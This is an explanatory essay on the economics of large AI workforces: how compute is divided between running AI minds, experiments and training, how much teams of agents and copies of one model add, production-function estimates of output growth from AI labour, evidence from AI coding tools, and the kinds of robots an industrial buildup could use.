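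Even the ratio is doubtful, because compute grew quickly over the same years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that estimates may credit researchers with gains that only larger computers made possible. Measuring λ would require changing the number of researchers while holding the state of knowledge and the compute for experiments fixed. That is almost impossible with people, but an AI developer could give the same project to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of a model.

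For AI researchers, Ord replaces the number of people with compute multiplied by efficiency:

L = C × A

In the running case, A is the number of minds that one FLOP/s supports, or 10^−15, so L is again 20 million. If the minds discover how to run themselves on half the compute, A doubles and the same chips support 40 million. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With λ at 0.5, doubling the chips raises the rate of progress by only 41%. But if λ is larger than β, each gain in efficiency adds researchers faster than ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate rises. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because the minds become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. He also points out that each round of improvement takes some minimum time, for instance to train the next model. Extra minds can make each round's gain larger, but may not make the round much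 shorter.

### What happened when researchers added agents

Most experiments so far involve small teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams of up to four on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so the members of a team had to share the steps available to a single agent. The study is therefore a small-scale test of how to divide a fixed amount of compute.

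The results depended almost entirely on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent, because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the last, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, a team whose agents worked independently 17%, and the other teams between 28% and 35%. Teams did slightly worse than a single agent at fixing software. Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

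Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide. Coordination overhead ranged from 58% for agents that worked independently to 515% for teams with both a coordinator and direct messages between members.

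Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested larger teams in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. They gave eight software projects to teams of between 1 and 32 agents and found that tokens used per agent were lowest at around eight agents. Tokens per agent can fall simply because each agent does less of the job, so this result doesn't show that eight agents work best. Total token use kept rising as the team grew. The comparison of team sizes measured token use but not the quality of the software.

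Part of the difficulty is that a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Eight agents have 28 pairs, 32 have 496, and the 20 million minds in the running case have about 200 trillion. An organisation that large would have to limit who talks to whom. If each coordinator supervised ten minds or ten lower coordinators, 20 million workers would need about eight layers and 2.2 million coordinators. The coordinators would use about a tenth of the compute, and each instruction from the top would pass through eight summaries on the way down.

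The largest of these experiments, in *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025), used up to 1,000 agents. Coordination took less than 10% of computing time up to 500 agents and then grew rapidly. The success rate fell from 95% with 10 agents to 84% with 1,000. This was a single system, and part of the slowdown came from the software it used to share information, so other systems may have quite different limits.

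Experiments with AI research agents show that parallel work can save time without saving compute. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared three automated laboratories that shared their papers with one laboratory working alone. The three reached higher accuracy sooner but cost $280 instead of $92, and they sometimes ran similar experiments before seeing one another's results. In *FormaTheoria*, parallel agents proved a theorem faster than agents working in sequence but did not use fewer tokens. An owner with spare chips can use parallel agents to finish sooner, while an owner who is short of chips may do better with fewer agents.

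### Copies that make the same mistakes

A thousand people who answer the same question make partly different mistakes, so their average is usually better than a typical individual answer. Copies of one AI system have much less variety. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of ρ, then N answers carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured ρ for rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth only 1.10 independent ones. At that correlation, 20 million answers would also be worth 1.10, because the equivalent number of independent answers can never exceed 1/ρ. Errors from different models had a lower correlation of 0.591, so any number of their answers would be worth at most about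 1.7 independent ones.

These were small models, but larger ones have the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the same formula, a large human crowd is equivalent to 3 to 10 independent forecasters, while models like these would be equivalent to at most 1.3, however many were used. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they shared more errors.

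Shared errors matter less when copies do different jobs, or when someone can easily check their answers. Only one of a million attempts at a proof has to succeed, although copies with the same blind spot may all miss it. The problem is worst for questions whose answers nobody can check for years, such as which line of research to fund. On those, 20 million copies will all agree but may give little more guidance than one.

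Copies would therefore tend to try the same ideas first, which might give them a lower λ than human researchers. But they could also raise λ by sharing notes faster than people and agreeing on who tries what. The experiments above don't show which effect is larger.

### Small models or large ones

A developer can often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, and keep much of the large model's ability at a lower running cost. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says he expects future small models to be much smarter for this reason. He adds that in games such as chess and Go, a developer can replace many runs of a small model with fewer runs of a larger, better-trained one.

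Cunningham and colleagues quantify this exchange by treating effective AI labour as Q^γ × K, where K is the compute used to run AI researchers, Q measures how capable they are, and γ is the value of capability relative to quantity. Q is tied to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that γ is 0.15 to 0.3, which means one extra point on the index is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more AI labour. They also cite work in which ten times the training compute adds about 15 points. On these figures, multiplying training compute by ten is worth roughly as much as multiplying the compute for running the model by 9 to 90.

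That strongly favours better models, but γ comes from a comparison published in 2023 and combines two studies that used different tasks and models. It also doesn't apply to work that the weaker model can't do at all, however many copies are run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a model of AI research. In that model, some research tasks still need a human and every task matters to the result, so extra copies working on the other tasks soon add little. More capable AI helps by reducing the share of tasks that need a human.

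In everyday work, many ordinary minds can earn more than one large mind that uses the same compute. Shulman thinks it plausible that a mind with far more training than any person could earn 4, 8 or 16 times as much as a typical person with a graduate degree. If such a mind used 100 times the compute of an ordinary one, its owner would earn more from 100 ordinary minds, as long as there was enough separate work for them. Small models suit routine work with answers that are easy to check, while a large model makes more sense for designing a factory or planning a research programme, where one bad decision can waste everyone else's work.

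### Running minds, or training and experimenting

Chips used for training or experiments can't run minds at the same time. Training therefore reduces output now, but it improves every future copy. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments and other training runs. They found no data on how much compute AI companies use to run AI researchers.

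If AI researchers need experiments as much as human ones do, filling every chip with minds would be a mistake. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add experiments to the research equation:

Ȧ = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

Here K is compute for experiments, L is human and AI labour together, θ is a constant, and φ does the same job as 1 − β in Ord's version. The function F combines the two inputs:

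F(K, L) = (aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight a sets how much compute matters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for instance through better design. When σ is below 1, the supply of experiments eventually limits research, however many minds take part. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, 100 times the labour raises F about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, slightly less than doubles it if σ is 0.5, and adds nothing if σ is zero.

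Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They assumed that each company bought the cheapest mix of staff and compute that could do its work. For example, if wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

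Their basic estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

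Both estimates use the same history, in which compute became much cheaper relative to wages and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. If raw compute is what matters, companies were replacing expensive people with cheap chips. But the largest models also grew so fast that the cost of one near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. If those experiments are what matters, companies spent more on them even as their price rose, as they would for something they couldn't do without.

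Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. The one-third share also looks very different from the 90% figure for OpenAI, although the two sources may define research compute differently. The estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, which is just below the threshold under which compute becomes a bottleneck.

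A year later, Cunningham and colleagues still described the evidence as inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the chips.

Compute might also be a weaker limit than past spending suggests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways around this limit, including predicting the results of large experiments from small ones and finding improvements that need no experiments. Millions of AI researchers would have good reason to look for them. Until someone measures σ, an owner would be wise to keep a large share of chips for experiments. In the running case, keeping half would leave enough chips to run 10 million minds.

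### Research or everyday production

A research result needs to be found only once, and then every copy and every factory can use it, whereas an hour of bookkeeping serves one customer. But bookkeepers can work independently, so doubling their number roughly doubles the accounts they can keep, at least until customers run out or other inputs become scarce. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes a similar point with Gustafson's law, according to which extra processors are often more useful for taking on more work than for finishing a fixed job sooner.

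If λ is 0.5, an owner who moves half of the 20 million minds from research to other work loses only 29% of research output. Extra researchers would also be more useful in some fields than others. Of the fields that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares, computational biology could use them better than particle physics, where they would soon be waiting for equipment.

AI research is an especially attractive use of compute because it can increase the supply of AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips if each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they see signs that it is rising. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so the true figure could be above or below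 15%.

Production benefits from having many minds and research can benefit from having fast ones, so the owner can split the chips between them. Half could run 10 million minds at human speed on paid work, and the other half could run 100,000 researchers at 100 times human speed. With λ at 0.5 and no waiting for experiments, those researchers would do seven times as much research as all the chips running 20 million minds at human speed. If experiments took up 10% of project time at human speed, the researchers would do about two-thirds as much as the 20 million.

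## Estimating economic output from AI labour

In a country with 67.5 million skilled office workers, the running case's 20 million AI minds would more than double the supply of cognitive work. Output would rise by much less, because the country would still have the same number of builders, machines and power stations. The size of the increase depends on how easily cognitive work can replace those other inputs. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from a slight rise in growth to output that doubles every year, and much of the gap comes from different assumptions about this.

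### How a production function works

A production function is a formula that turns an economy's inputs into its output. Let L be cognitive labour and R be everything else, which covers physical labour, machines, buildings and land:

Y = F(L, R)

Economists usually assume that doubling every input doubles output, since a country could build a second copy of each farm and factory. Doubling labour L alone adds less output, and how much less depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, as with researchers and experiments. If σ is zero and each baker needs an oven, extra bakers without ovens add no bread. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, each extra baker adds as much bread as the one before, however few ovens there are.

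*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, last revised 2025), a review of the theory, puts σ for labour and capital as a whole at or below 1 today. The running case needs σ for cognitive labour against everything else, which could be different, and AI could change that value.

The usual formula is the one that Whitfill and Wu applied to research. If cognitive labour grows by a factor m, R stays the same, and a is cognitive labour's share of output at the start, then output grows by this factor:

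(a × m^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − a)^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches m^a, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. For perfect substitutes, the result is a × m + 1 − a.

### The running case

Suppose that the 67.5 million human cognitive workers, half the number of full-time workers in the United States, account for 40% of output. These numbers are illustrative. Adding the 88 million worker-equivalents from the AI minds gives:

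Cognitive labour: (67.5 + 88) / 67.5 ≈ 2.3 times as much

Output at σ = 0.5: 1 / (0.4/2.3 + 0.6) ≈ 1.29

Output at σ = 1: 2.3^0.4 ≈ 1.40

Output with perfect substitutes: 0.4 × 2.3 + 0.6 = 1.52

| Elasticity | Output with 2.3 times the cognitive labour | Output with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 15.8 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1.52 | About 400 |

The three results for 2.3 times the labour are fairly close, so a modest AI population would be worth having under any of these assumptions. At 1,000 times the labour, they differ by a factor of 240. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour can't raise output by more than 67% (to 1/0.6 times its original level), because the other inputs haven't grown.

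The headcount matters much less when σ is low and the population is large. The same chips would run 400 million minds based on Epoch's token count, or 2 billion based on the low end of Carlsmith's range. At σ = 0.5, output would rise by 63% with 400 million minds and by 66% with 2 billion. The headcount still matters at the lowest population estimate, since 200,000 minds would add only about half a percent to output whatever the elasticity.

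The elasticity also affects how many minds anyone would want to run. The United States produced about $29 trillion in 2024. If 40% of that went to 67.5 million people working 2,000 hours each, an hour of cognitive work was worth about $86. After the AI minds arrive, one more hour is worth about $27 at σ = 0.5 and $52 at σ = 1. At $27 an hour, an AI mind running all year would earn about $240,000, eight times Shulman's price for an H100, so owners would keep adding them. With 1,000 times the cognitive labour and σ = 0.5, an extra hour would be worth 0.025 cents, but the electricity for it would cost about 11 cents, at 1.1 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Owners would therefore stop adding minds before cognitive labour reached 50 times its original amount, even if the chips were free.

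All of these figures are one-off gains. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, distinguishes a one-time shift in productive capacity from a lasting acceleration in growth, and says the critical question about AI is which of the two it will produce. If the country took ten years to put the 20 million minds to work, a 29% gain would add about 2.6 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards.

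### When the other inputs grow too

Shulman rejects the assumption that everything else stays fixed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he points out that doubling a place's population at least doubles its output once capital has had time to adjust. Japan has few natural resources per person, but it has many times Singapore's population and a much larger economy. In the production function, this means increasing L and R by the same factor. If both grow 1,000-fold, so does output, whatever the value of σ.

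Computers have so far multiplied only a few kinds of work. Shulman gives the example of human computers, the people who once did calculations by hand. Historically, each doubling of the amount of computing has raised the computer industry's revenue by roughly 15%, or about a fifth of a doubling. Shulman expects this to rise to a full doubling or more as AI becomes able to replace people.

The comparison with Japan works because a new person can think, lift, drive and build. An AI mind on a chip can only think, so Shulman's conclusion depends on robots supplying the physical labour. Building capital also takes time. Liberty Street Economics notes that demand from AI has already pushed up the price of memory chips, even though investment is far below the level Shulman has in mind.

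*Taking AGI Literally*, a draft by the economist Cunningham, estimates output if AI can do every human task, including physical ones through robots. He starts with 100 million human-equivalent AI workers in the United States and assumes that the effective labour force then doubles each year. Using a Cobb-Douglas function with a labour share of two-thirds, he says that output would rise by a third a year. That seems to be a slip, since doubling labour would multiply output by 2^(2/3), a rise of about 59%. Investment would then raise the capital stock too, and output would soon roughly double every year until land, energy or minerals ran short.

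Cunningham also considers the objection that new technology takes decades to spread. Suppose firms close only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. If potential output doubles every year, it reaches 32 times its starting level after five years. Even 3.5% of the gap is then a large amount, and actual output has more than doubled. In this calculation, slow adoption delays the boom by a few years but doesn't prevent it. The result depends on potential output continuing to double, but firms that are slow to adopt AI would probably also be slow to build the capital it needs.

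Other economists expect far less. Charles Jones, whose research equation appeared above, accepts that AI abilities will keep growing very rapidly but thinks they will add only modestly to economic growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Cunningham thinks he and Jones disagree mainly about when AI will be able to do everything, and less about what would happen then. He finds a Forecasting Research Institute survey harder to explain. The experts surveyed considered a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and they still expected only about 1.5% extra GDP growth compared with slow progress.

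### Which kinds of work hold growth back

Whether scarce human work limits growth depends on which work remains scarce. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if that work also grows or becomes infinitely valuable. Examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, which means the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, literature and much academic economics may be supplementary.

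He then assumes that computers can do any work at some finite cost in compute, controlling machines where the work is physical, and that compute grows without limit. Owners would eventually put compute to work on every bottleneck, because leaving even one to a fixed number of people would hold back everything else. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is total compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People and computers multiply each other's output until full automation, after which their contributions are added together.

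In the running case, 20 million accelerators do the work of 88 million people, so the 67.5 million human cognitive workers do as much as about 15 million more accelerators would. If cognitive work were the only input, doubling the chips would raise output by 56%. Once cognitive labour reached 1,000 times its original level, people would supply only 0.1% of the work, so doubling the chips would almost double output. Wages would rise no higher than the cost of the compute that could replace a worker, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

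In the long run, output in Restrepo's economy grows as fast as compute. If AI also does the science, output grows faster than compute by a constant factor, but he finds no explosive growth. This conclusion assumes that compute grows at a rate set outside the model. However, a richer economy could buy more chips, and AI scientists could improve them. Either would make compute growth depend on output growth.

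Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes a different assumption by supposing that machines can never do some physical bottleneck tasks at any price. Physical tasks that people find easy, such as gripping and walking, can take far more computing than mathematics. Under Bara's assumption, workers keep a permanent share of income. If that share is half and the production function is Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), doubling compute raises output by 41%. Growth can therefore still be rapid with a permanent bottleneck, though it would not be if σ were lower.

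In Bara's numerical example, physical work resists automation for 92 years, but that estimate isn't usable because two of the inputs are far too small. The world's computing capacity is about 10^22 operations per second, but the example uses 10^22 per year, which is about 30 million times too low. It also includes only half a million workers.

A lack of training data could also protect some human jobs. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns each task from data that firms produce by doing it. Automation can be fast at first, but if the capital stock is fixed, the share of tasks left to people then shrinks slowly, and a long tail of tasks remains cheaper for people to do. If the capital stock can grow, output explodes in a finite time even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. These results are theoretical, and the paper doesn't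 estimate how many years either stage would take.

### Assumptions that give faster or explosive growth

Trammell and Korinek compare many such models in one framework. They separate the automation of production, where machines can make more machines, from the automation of research. Their results can be stated using two exponents from Jones's equation, λ for the returns to extra researchers and β for the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

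| What machines can do | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production only | Technology stays the same | Steady, and fast if machines copy themselves quickly |
| Production only | Machines keep improving | Accelerates without limit |
| Production only | Land and resources earn 5% of income, at σ = 1 | Steady, but more than ten times faster than before automation |
| Production only | Some fixed resource has σ below 1 | Eventually stops |
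| Research only | λ is smaller than β | A temporary boost, then slow growth |
| Research only | λ is larger than β | Explosive |

Automating production changes growth under almost any standard assumptions, but the effect of automating research alone is much less certain. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that λ/β, the long-run ratio of technology growth to growth in research inputs, is about one-third for the whole economy. At that value, automating research would raise technology's long-run growth rate only from a third to a half of the population growth rate. With a fixed population, growth would eventually fade.

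The ratio varies widely between fields, though. Estimates are about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software, assuming neither industry benefited from discoveries elsewhere. Research productivity may also have declined partly because the profession hired less able researchers as it grew, which would not happen with copies of the best AI researcher. Correcting for this raises the economy-wide ratio to about 0.6, still below 1.

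Even a temporary boost could be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, as many as there are human researchers in the world, if the software were as capable and efficient as a brain. They also point out that these AI researchers could invent the machines that automate production, which would make the acceleration permanent.

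### When the slow sectors dominate

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how sectors with little productivity growth can take up a growing share of an economy's spending. As goods from the fast-improving sectors become cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and overall growth falls towards that of the slow sectors. The same happens in the running case at σ = 0.5, where multiplying cognitive labour by 2.3 cuts its share of income from 40% to 22%. Multiplying it by 1,000 cuts the share to less than 0.1%, and nearly all spending then goes on things AI minds have not made more plentiful.

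The economist Matt Clancy makes a similar argument about research in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year and the workers they replace move to the other tasks. If each task also needs 1% more hours every year because ideas are getting harder to find, growth stays at a steady 2%. On this view, rapid automation of docks, assembly lines and arithmetic was compatible with a century of 2% growth in the United States, and automation of thinking may be too.

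Besiroglu answers that machines which do 75% of all tasks could still raise output by a factor of 10 to 100, because people could concentrate on the rest. A model of tasks in Trammell and Korinek's review makes it possible to check this. Let u be the share of tasks that only people can do. If machines supply unlimited amounts of the other tasks and all workers move to the ones that remain, output can rise by a factor of up to:

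u^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 25% | 4 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 460 | 10,000 |

With a quarter of tasks left to people, a tenfold gain requires σ to be at least 0.4, and a hundredfold gain requires 0.7. Besiroglu's range is therefore possible, but not if tasks are very poor substitutes. The formula also leaves out machines and land that tasks might share. In the running case, suppose that physical labour accounts for 20 of the remaining 60 percentage points of output, and that all 67.5 million cognitive workers move into physical work, doubling the physical workforce. The limit at σ = 0.5 then rises only from 1.67 to 2, because the buildings and equipment stay the same.

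Besiroglu adds that the slow tasks become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper, so companies put more effort into automating them. Clancy agrees, but says this has always been true and growth still hasn't sped up. Besiroglu thinks AI differs because earlier machines each replaced a small part of production, while more compute could automate many tasks at once. They end up agreeing that explosive growth most likely requires automation to accelerate or become complete, but disagree about how likely this is. Besiroglu gives a 65% chance that, once AI does the vast majority of tasks, the economy will grow at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy gives this a 10% to 20% chance.

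GDP may also be a poor measure of the output from AI labour. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technological progress could speed up enormously with little change in measured growth. Real GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending, so a product that becomes very cheap soon counts for little. If a country made 1,000 times as many drones and no more haircuts, its GDP might rise only modestly despite the large increase in its military capacity. An estimate of industrial or military capacity should therefore count physical goods as well as GDP.

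### Whether anyone would buy the output

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas reviewed growth forecasts and the economic theory behind them and found no support for the objection that full automation would make the economy collapse for lack of demand. Imas quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that a fully automated economy must decline because the people who lose their jobs are also the customers. But production would still generate income for the owners of the machines, who could spend it, invest it or pay it in taxes. A slump is still possible while incomes shift from workers to owners.

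Weak demand for what machines can make may also limit growth. Understanding AI's *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth* casts doubt on forecasts of 30% annual growth, which would make the world about 1,000 times richer in a generation. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, the arts and religious services among the services that customers may still prefer humans to provide. If people spent most of their extra income on such services, the Baumol effect would keep growth slow.

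Cunningham replies that a preference for human services affects how much of the income goes to workers, while the output of everything else keeps doubling. He adds that for 200 years people have mostly moved away from human services, replacing local tailors and musicians with factory clothes and recordings. Shulman uses the example of childcare, where a robot nanny could be available all day and night, never lose patience, and draw on experience with millions of children. If incomes were fairly equal, a parent who wanted an hour of human care would have to work about an hour to pay for it. He thinks few parents would do that for worse care, though this is a guess about people who have never met such a robot.

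Neither reply shows that households would want 1,000 times as much of everything. Governments could still buy what households don't want, and there is no obvious limit to how many weapons a state that fears its neighbours would want.

### What companies have gained from AI so far

Software offers the best evidence on how AI labour turns into finished products, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials of early autocomplete tools, covering 4,867 developers, and found that access to the tools raised the number of completed tasks by 26% (standard error 10 percentage points).

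Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, up to the arrival of agents that work unsupervised. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The gains from all generations of tools together shrank at each stage on the way to a finished product:

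| Stage | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. They attribute the difference to the human work at later stages, such as review, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. If that value applied to the whole running case, multiplying cognitive labour by 2.3 would raise output by 16%, and no number of minds could raise it by more than 19%.

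The figure of 0.25 may be too low even for software. AI tools may write longer code for the same job, so 17 times as many lines is probably much less than 17 times as much useful work. Each release may also contain more than before. But the extra software doesn't seem to have reached many users. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

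*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company nearly doubled it in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept rising with experience. After strict controls for other changes at the company, the estimated gain was 50%. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The company paid for unlimited AI use, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound on what a typical firm would gain.

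By the end, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests. If the other 10% had been the only human work left, output could have risen tenfold. Output only doubled because people still had to decide what to build, direct the tools and check the results. Pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers gained most in newer projects and hardly at all in old ones.

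These studies show that human bottlenecks can absorb most of a large gain in one kind of work. But they measure σ while people still do some of the stages, and it could be very different once machines can do all of them. In the table of tasks left to people, cutting the human share from 50% to 25% at σ = 0.5 raises the limit from 4 to 16, while cutting it from 10% to 1% raises it from 100 to 10,000. Small gains today are equally consistent with very large gains later and with a last few tasks holding output down for decades.

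Better evidence would come from cases where AI takes over a stage of work that had been holding up the rest. The company that He and colleagues studied is an early example. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and the rates at which developers reversed or repaired changes stayed flat. If those rates stay flat as human reviewers withdraw, review was a temporary bottleneck, but if faults start to build up unnoticed, the company still needs the reviewers.

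## Adding robots of different kinds

An AI mind in a data centre can design a bridge, order the steel and draw up the building schedule, but it can't pour the concrete. In the running case at σ = 0.5, no number of minds could raise output by more than 67%. Raising it further takes more physical work, so the minds need robots to direct.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from the group Forethought, describes how the supply of robots might grow. Davidson and Hadshar use "industrial explosion" to mean a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories where robots do all the physical work, and finally controls machines on the scale of molecules.

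### People directed by AI

The first stage could start quickly because it relies on existing human workers. Each would wear a phone or a similar device with a camera and microphone, and an AI mind would watch the work and give advice. AI minds could also redesign processes and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three rough gains: a factor of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run organisations and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs. The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

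The factor for workers is based on two studies of how much output varies within a firm. A worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times the average in one study and 1.9 times in the other. If output follows a normal distribution, only about one worker in 700 produces that much. Part of the best workers' advantage is knowing what to do next, which AI can tell other workers through an earpiece, but strength and manual skill are harder to pass on. Doubling everyone's output therefore seems optimistic unless AI finds better methods than any worker now uses, which Davidson and Hadshar think is possible.

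The factor of 3 for organisations looks too high. It comes from studies in which firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. In the technical post *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder uses US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. He estimates that AI could close about a third of such gaps, because the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error. That gives a gain of about 17%.

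Moving office workers into manual jobs could double the manual workforce in the United States, where the running case assumes equal numbers of each. Worldwide it would add less than 40%, since about a billion of the world's 3.7 billion workers do knowledge work. Even in the United States, the benefit depends on having enough AI minds to replace them. Suppose that cognitive labour grows by a factor c and physical labour by a factor p, that they account for 40% and 20% of output, and that machines, buildings and land stay the same. With σ at 0.5, output grows by this factor:

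1 / (0.4/c + 0.2/p + 0.4)

If the 20 million minds double the productivity of manual workers and nobody changes jobs, output rises by a factor of 1.48. If all the office workers move to manual work instead, the factor falls to 1.32, because the minds then have to do all the office work. With 400 million minds, moving them all raises the factor from 1.94 to 2.15.

Better organisation would multiply these results. A 17% gain would raise 1.48 to 1.7, and a tripling would raise it to 4.4. Having AI direct human workers could therefore be very valuable in the running case, but a tenfold increase would also require many more machines and buildings.

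### What different robots are good for

Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Machines already do skilled work when a person controls them. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. Binder concludes from such cases that hardware is not the bottleneck. He also points out that amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. But these people have a lifetime of practice at handling objects, and better control won't stop a robot's joints from wearing out.

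The table compares the main types. Its prices and power figures are rough, because each type covers many different machines.

| Type | Suitable work | Price | Power | Ease of manufacture | Computing on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Jobs that use tools, stairs and workstations made for people | $13,500 for a child-sized model, perhaps $30,000 for a full-sized one in mass production | About 1 kW | Hard, with 20 to 40 precision gearboxes each | Enough for balance and reflexes |
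| Fixed arm | Repeated work at one station | Tens of thousands of dollars | Hundreds of watts to several kW | Well established | Little, since a cable can link it to a nearby computer |
| Vehicle | Haulage, digging, farming | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Tens of kW or more | Easy for the existing car industry | A lot, since it can't wait for a reply before braking |
| Small drone | Inspection, light delivery | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Roughly 100 W or more in flight | Easy, even in small workshops | Enough to fly, with weight as the limit |
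| Molecular machine | Building materials and other machines atom by atom | Unknown | Tiny for each machine, large for fast production | Nobody can yet build a general-purpose one | Almost none |

A robot's AI can run in a data centre, and in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder assumes that robot bodies have no computers of their own. This makes the bodies cheaper and lets the chips serve another robot while one is charging. But light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and back, and the model also needs time to respond. This delay is short enough for planning a repair but may be too long for stopping a fall, so a legged robot probably needs a small computer on board. It would also need a way to stop safely if the connection fails.

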